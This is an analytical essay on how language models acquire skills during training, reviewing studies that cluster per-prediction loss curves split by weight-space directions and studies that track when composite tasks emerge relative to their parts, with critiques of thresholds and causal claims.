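Tests on chosen tasks can only reveal sudden improvements in the skills those tasks measure. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) instead look for groups of predictions that improve at the same times. Because one prediction may depend on several skills, they also split each prediction's loss curve according to the direction in which the network's weights moved.

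Between two nearby checkpoints, the change in loss on one prediction is approximately

Σ (slope of the loss along direction b) × (distance the weights moved along b),

where the sum runs over perpendicular directions b in weight space. For example, suppose the slopes along two directions are −2 and 1, and the weights move 0.1 along each. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.1, so the loss falls by 0.1 altogether. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature, which made little difference in practice. Adding up the contributions of one direction over training gives each prediction a separate curve for that direction.

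They repeatedly computed the direction along which the loss curved most sharply at that point in training, among directions perpendicular to those they already had. They kept only directions along which the average loss fell. For each direction, they dropped the predictions whose loss rose along it and used a clustering program to group the remaining curves by shape.

They checked the method on three-digit addition, where the skills are known. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters and followed its loss on 5,000 answer digits. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, but not by whether they receive a carry. The table compares the methods by their best carry cluster for the tens and hundreds digits. The last column gives the share of clusters whose sharpest change of pace came after step 1,000, when the average loss had leveled off.

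| Curves in the clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with late changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each prediction | 51% | 0% |
| Split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| Split by random direction | 90% | 3% |
| Split by direction of sharpest curvature | 97% | 36% |

Carries reach these digits about half the time, so a cluster with 51% carries is no better than a random selection. The cluster with 97% carries is a clear success, and it contained about 74% of the carries that remained after the program discarded outliers. Even random directions gave a cluster with 90% carries, so most of the improvement came from splitting the loss, whatever the direction. The choice of direction mattered more for finding late changes.

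The last column is weaker evidence of sudden learning. Every curve has a point where its pace changes most sharply, even if it changes slowly throughout, so the measure shows when a change happened but not how abrupt it was. A drop along one direction can also coincide with a rise along another, leaving the prediction no better.

A carry cluster also doesn't prove that the network was learning to detect carries. A network that has learned only Base Add might give the digit without a carry a probability of 0.9 instead of the best value, 0.55. Moving toward 0.55 would lower the average loss by lowering the loss on every question with a carry, while raising it on every other question. Since the method drops predictions whose loss rises along a direction, the remaining ones would form a perfect carry cluster. To test for this, researchers could undo the movement along the direction in the trained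 network and check whether it then answers as if no carry had arrived.

### Grammatical patterns in Wikipedia text

Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They followed 12,600 predictions along 26 directions. They described the clusters by the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it, then refined the descriptions by hand. For 22 of the directions, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description.

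One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the curves for two clusters moved in opposite ways. One cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. As in the carry example, a change in the model's guess may have helped one group and hurt the other. Many of the curves for single directions changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same predictions fell smoothly. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed only a simpler pattern, the completion of nouns that are split into several tokens.

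These results support the idea that a language model can undergo many changes while its loss curve stays smooth. They are less certain than the arithmetic results because nobody knows the true skills in Wikipedia text, so the descriptions can't be checked against known answers. Random groups of predictions, labeled in the same way, would be a useful baseline. The clusters are also grammatical patterns, and nothing in the results indicates that one is an intermediate result for another. Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that a single direction could mix several concepts and that the best choice of directions is still an open question. The method would be hard to apply to larger models because it needs many closely spaced checkpoints.

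### When composed tasks first succeed

Researchers can study composition directly by building tasks with known parts and testing a model on them throughout pretraining. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using published checkpoints of the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia models, which have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They describe nine models, but their main comparison includes ten. They took about 20 checkpoints of each, from at most the first trillion tokens of training.

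The 53 simple tasks include copying, changing a word to capitals, forming plurals, translating single words, arithmetic and logic. The 38 composite tasks chain such operations. One puts "run" in the -ing form and in capitals to give "RUNNING", and another translates "hola" into English and reverses the spelling to give "olleh". A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of answers exactly right.

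Liu and colleagues expected a composite task to appear no earlier than its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases (71%), though that total doesn't match the 38 composite tasks. In 19 cases the composite appeared before one of its parts, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved finding a first letter, possibly because the simple task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite tasks need only the first letter of a single word, which may be easier.

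The paper also describes composite tasks as reliably following their parts, which is too strong for a figure of 71%. Several features of the test make this order likely even if models don't build composites from their parts:

- A composite that appears at the same checkpoint as its parts counts as a success. Twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion tokens apart, although the paper gives a spacing of about 20 billion, and a lot of learning can happen in between.
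- The threshold favors simple tasks. If a model is right 85% of the time on one part and 90% on the other, and its errors are independent, it gets about 77% of composites right. It then misses the threshold although it has both skills and can combine them.
- Fourteen of the 38 composites involve reversing a word, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. If the count includes them, tasks that a model never learned help to confirm the expected order.

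The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, although the models had trained on different data.

This agreement depends on how one defines learning. With a threshold of 50% accuracy, the average correlation was 0.86, but with a threshold of half the model's best accuracy on the task, it fell to 0.53. Liu and colleagues explain that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. For instance, a model whose accuracy peaks at 10% passes at 5%. That is a reasonable objection to relative thresholds, but fixed thresholds may exaggerate the agreement, because all the tasks a model never learns tie for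 last place in its order, and different models tend to fail on the same tasks.

### Predicting the learning curve of a composite

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations indicate when it learned a task. They represented each task by the model's average activations on prompts it answered correctly. To predict a composite task's learning curve, they combined the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to those with similar activations. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they made predictions from simple tasks alone, the average error in predicted accuracy rose from about 10 to 24 percentage points.

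Composites therefore resemble one another in ways that their simple parts don't capture. This could be because they share a difficulty in chaining operations, or just because many of them share a part, such as translation into French. The method needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, so it can reconstruct how the model learned a skill but can't forecast skills that the model still lacks.

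### Order does not prove dependence

Even if every composite had appeared after its parts, this wouldn't show that the model built it from them. Frequency alone can produce such an order, as it did in the parity trees of Minniti and colleagues. The -ing forms of verbs are much more common in lowercase than in capitals, so a model has more opportunities to learn "running" than "RUNNING". A composite and its parts may also all depend on another skill, such as following the pattern of the examples in a prompt.

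Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the dependencies reflect how they designed the tasks, and they make no claim about the model's internal steps. They cite Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), who found that language models use both compositional and direct processing on composed tasks. A model that processes a composed task directly could still learn it after learning its parts.

The opposite order is also inconclusive, because a model that learns the composite task first may still compute the part internally before it can give that part as an answer. In Naidu and colleagues' addition networks, for example, probes could decode carries while the loss on the answers was still flat.

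Changing the training data would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could remove French translations from the text, train a new model and see whether it takes longer to learn to translate words into French capitals than to learn other tasks of similar difficulty. When Michaud and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for parity, leaving out the four-bit parts, no network learned the composite. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work that defines one skill as depending on another if training on the second reduces the data needed to learn the first. That work concerns training after pretraining, where such experiments require less compute.

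Researchers could use activation patching to test whether a finished model uses an intermediate result. If a model turns "hello" into "BONJOUR" by first finding "bonjour", then replacing only its representation of "bonjour" with that of another French word should make it output the other word in capitals. To find out whether the model relied on this step when it first learned the task, researchers would need to repeat the test on checkpoints from that time.
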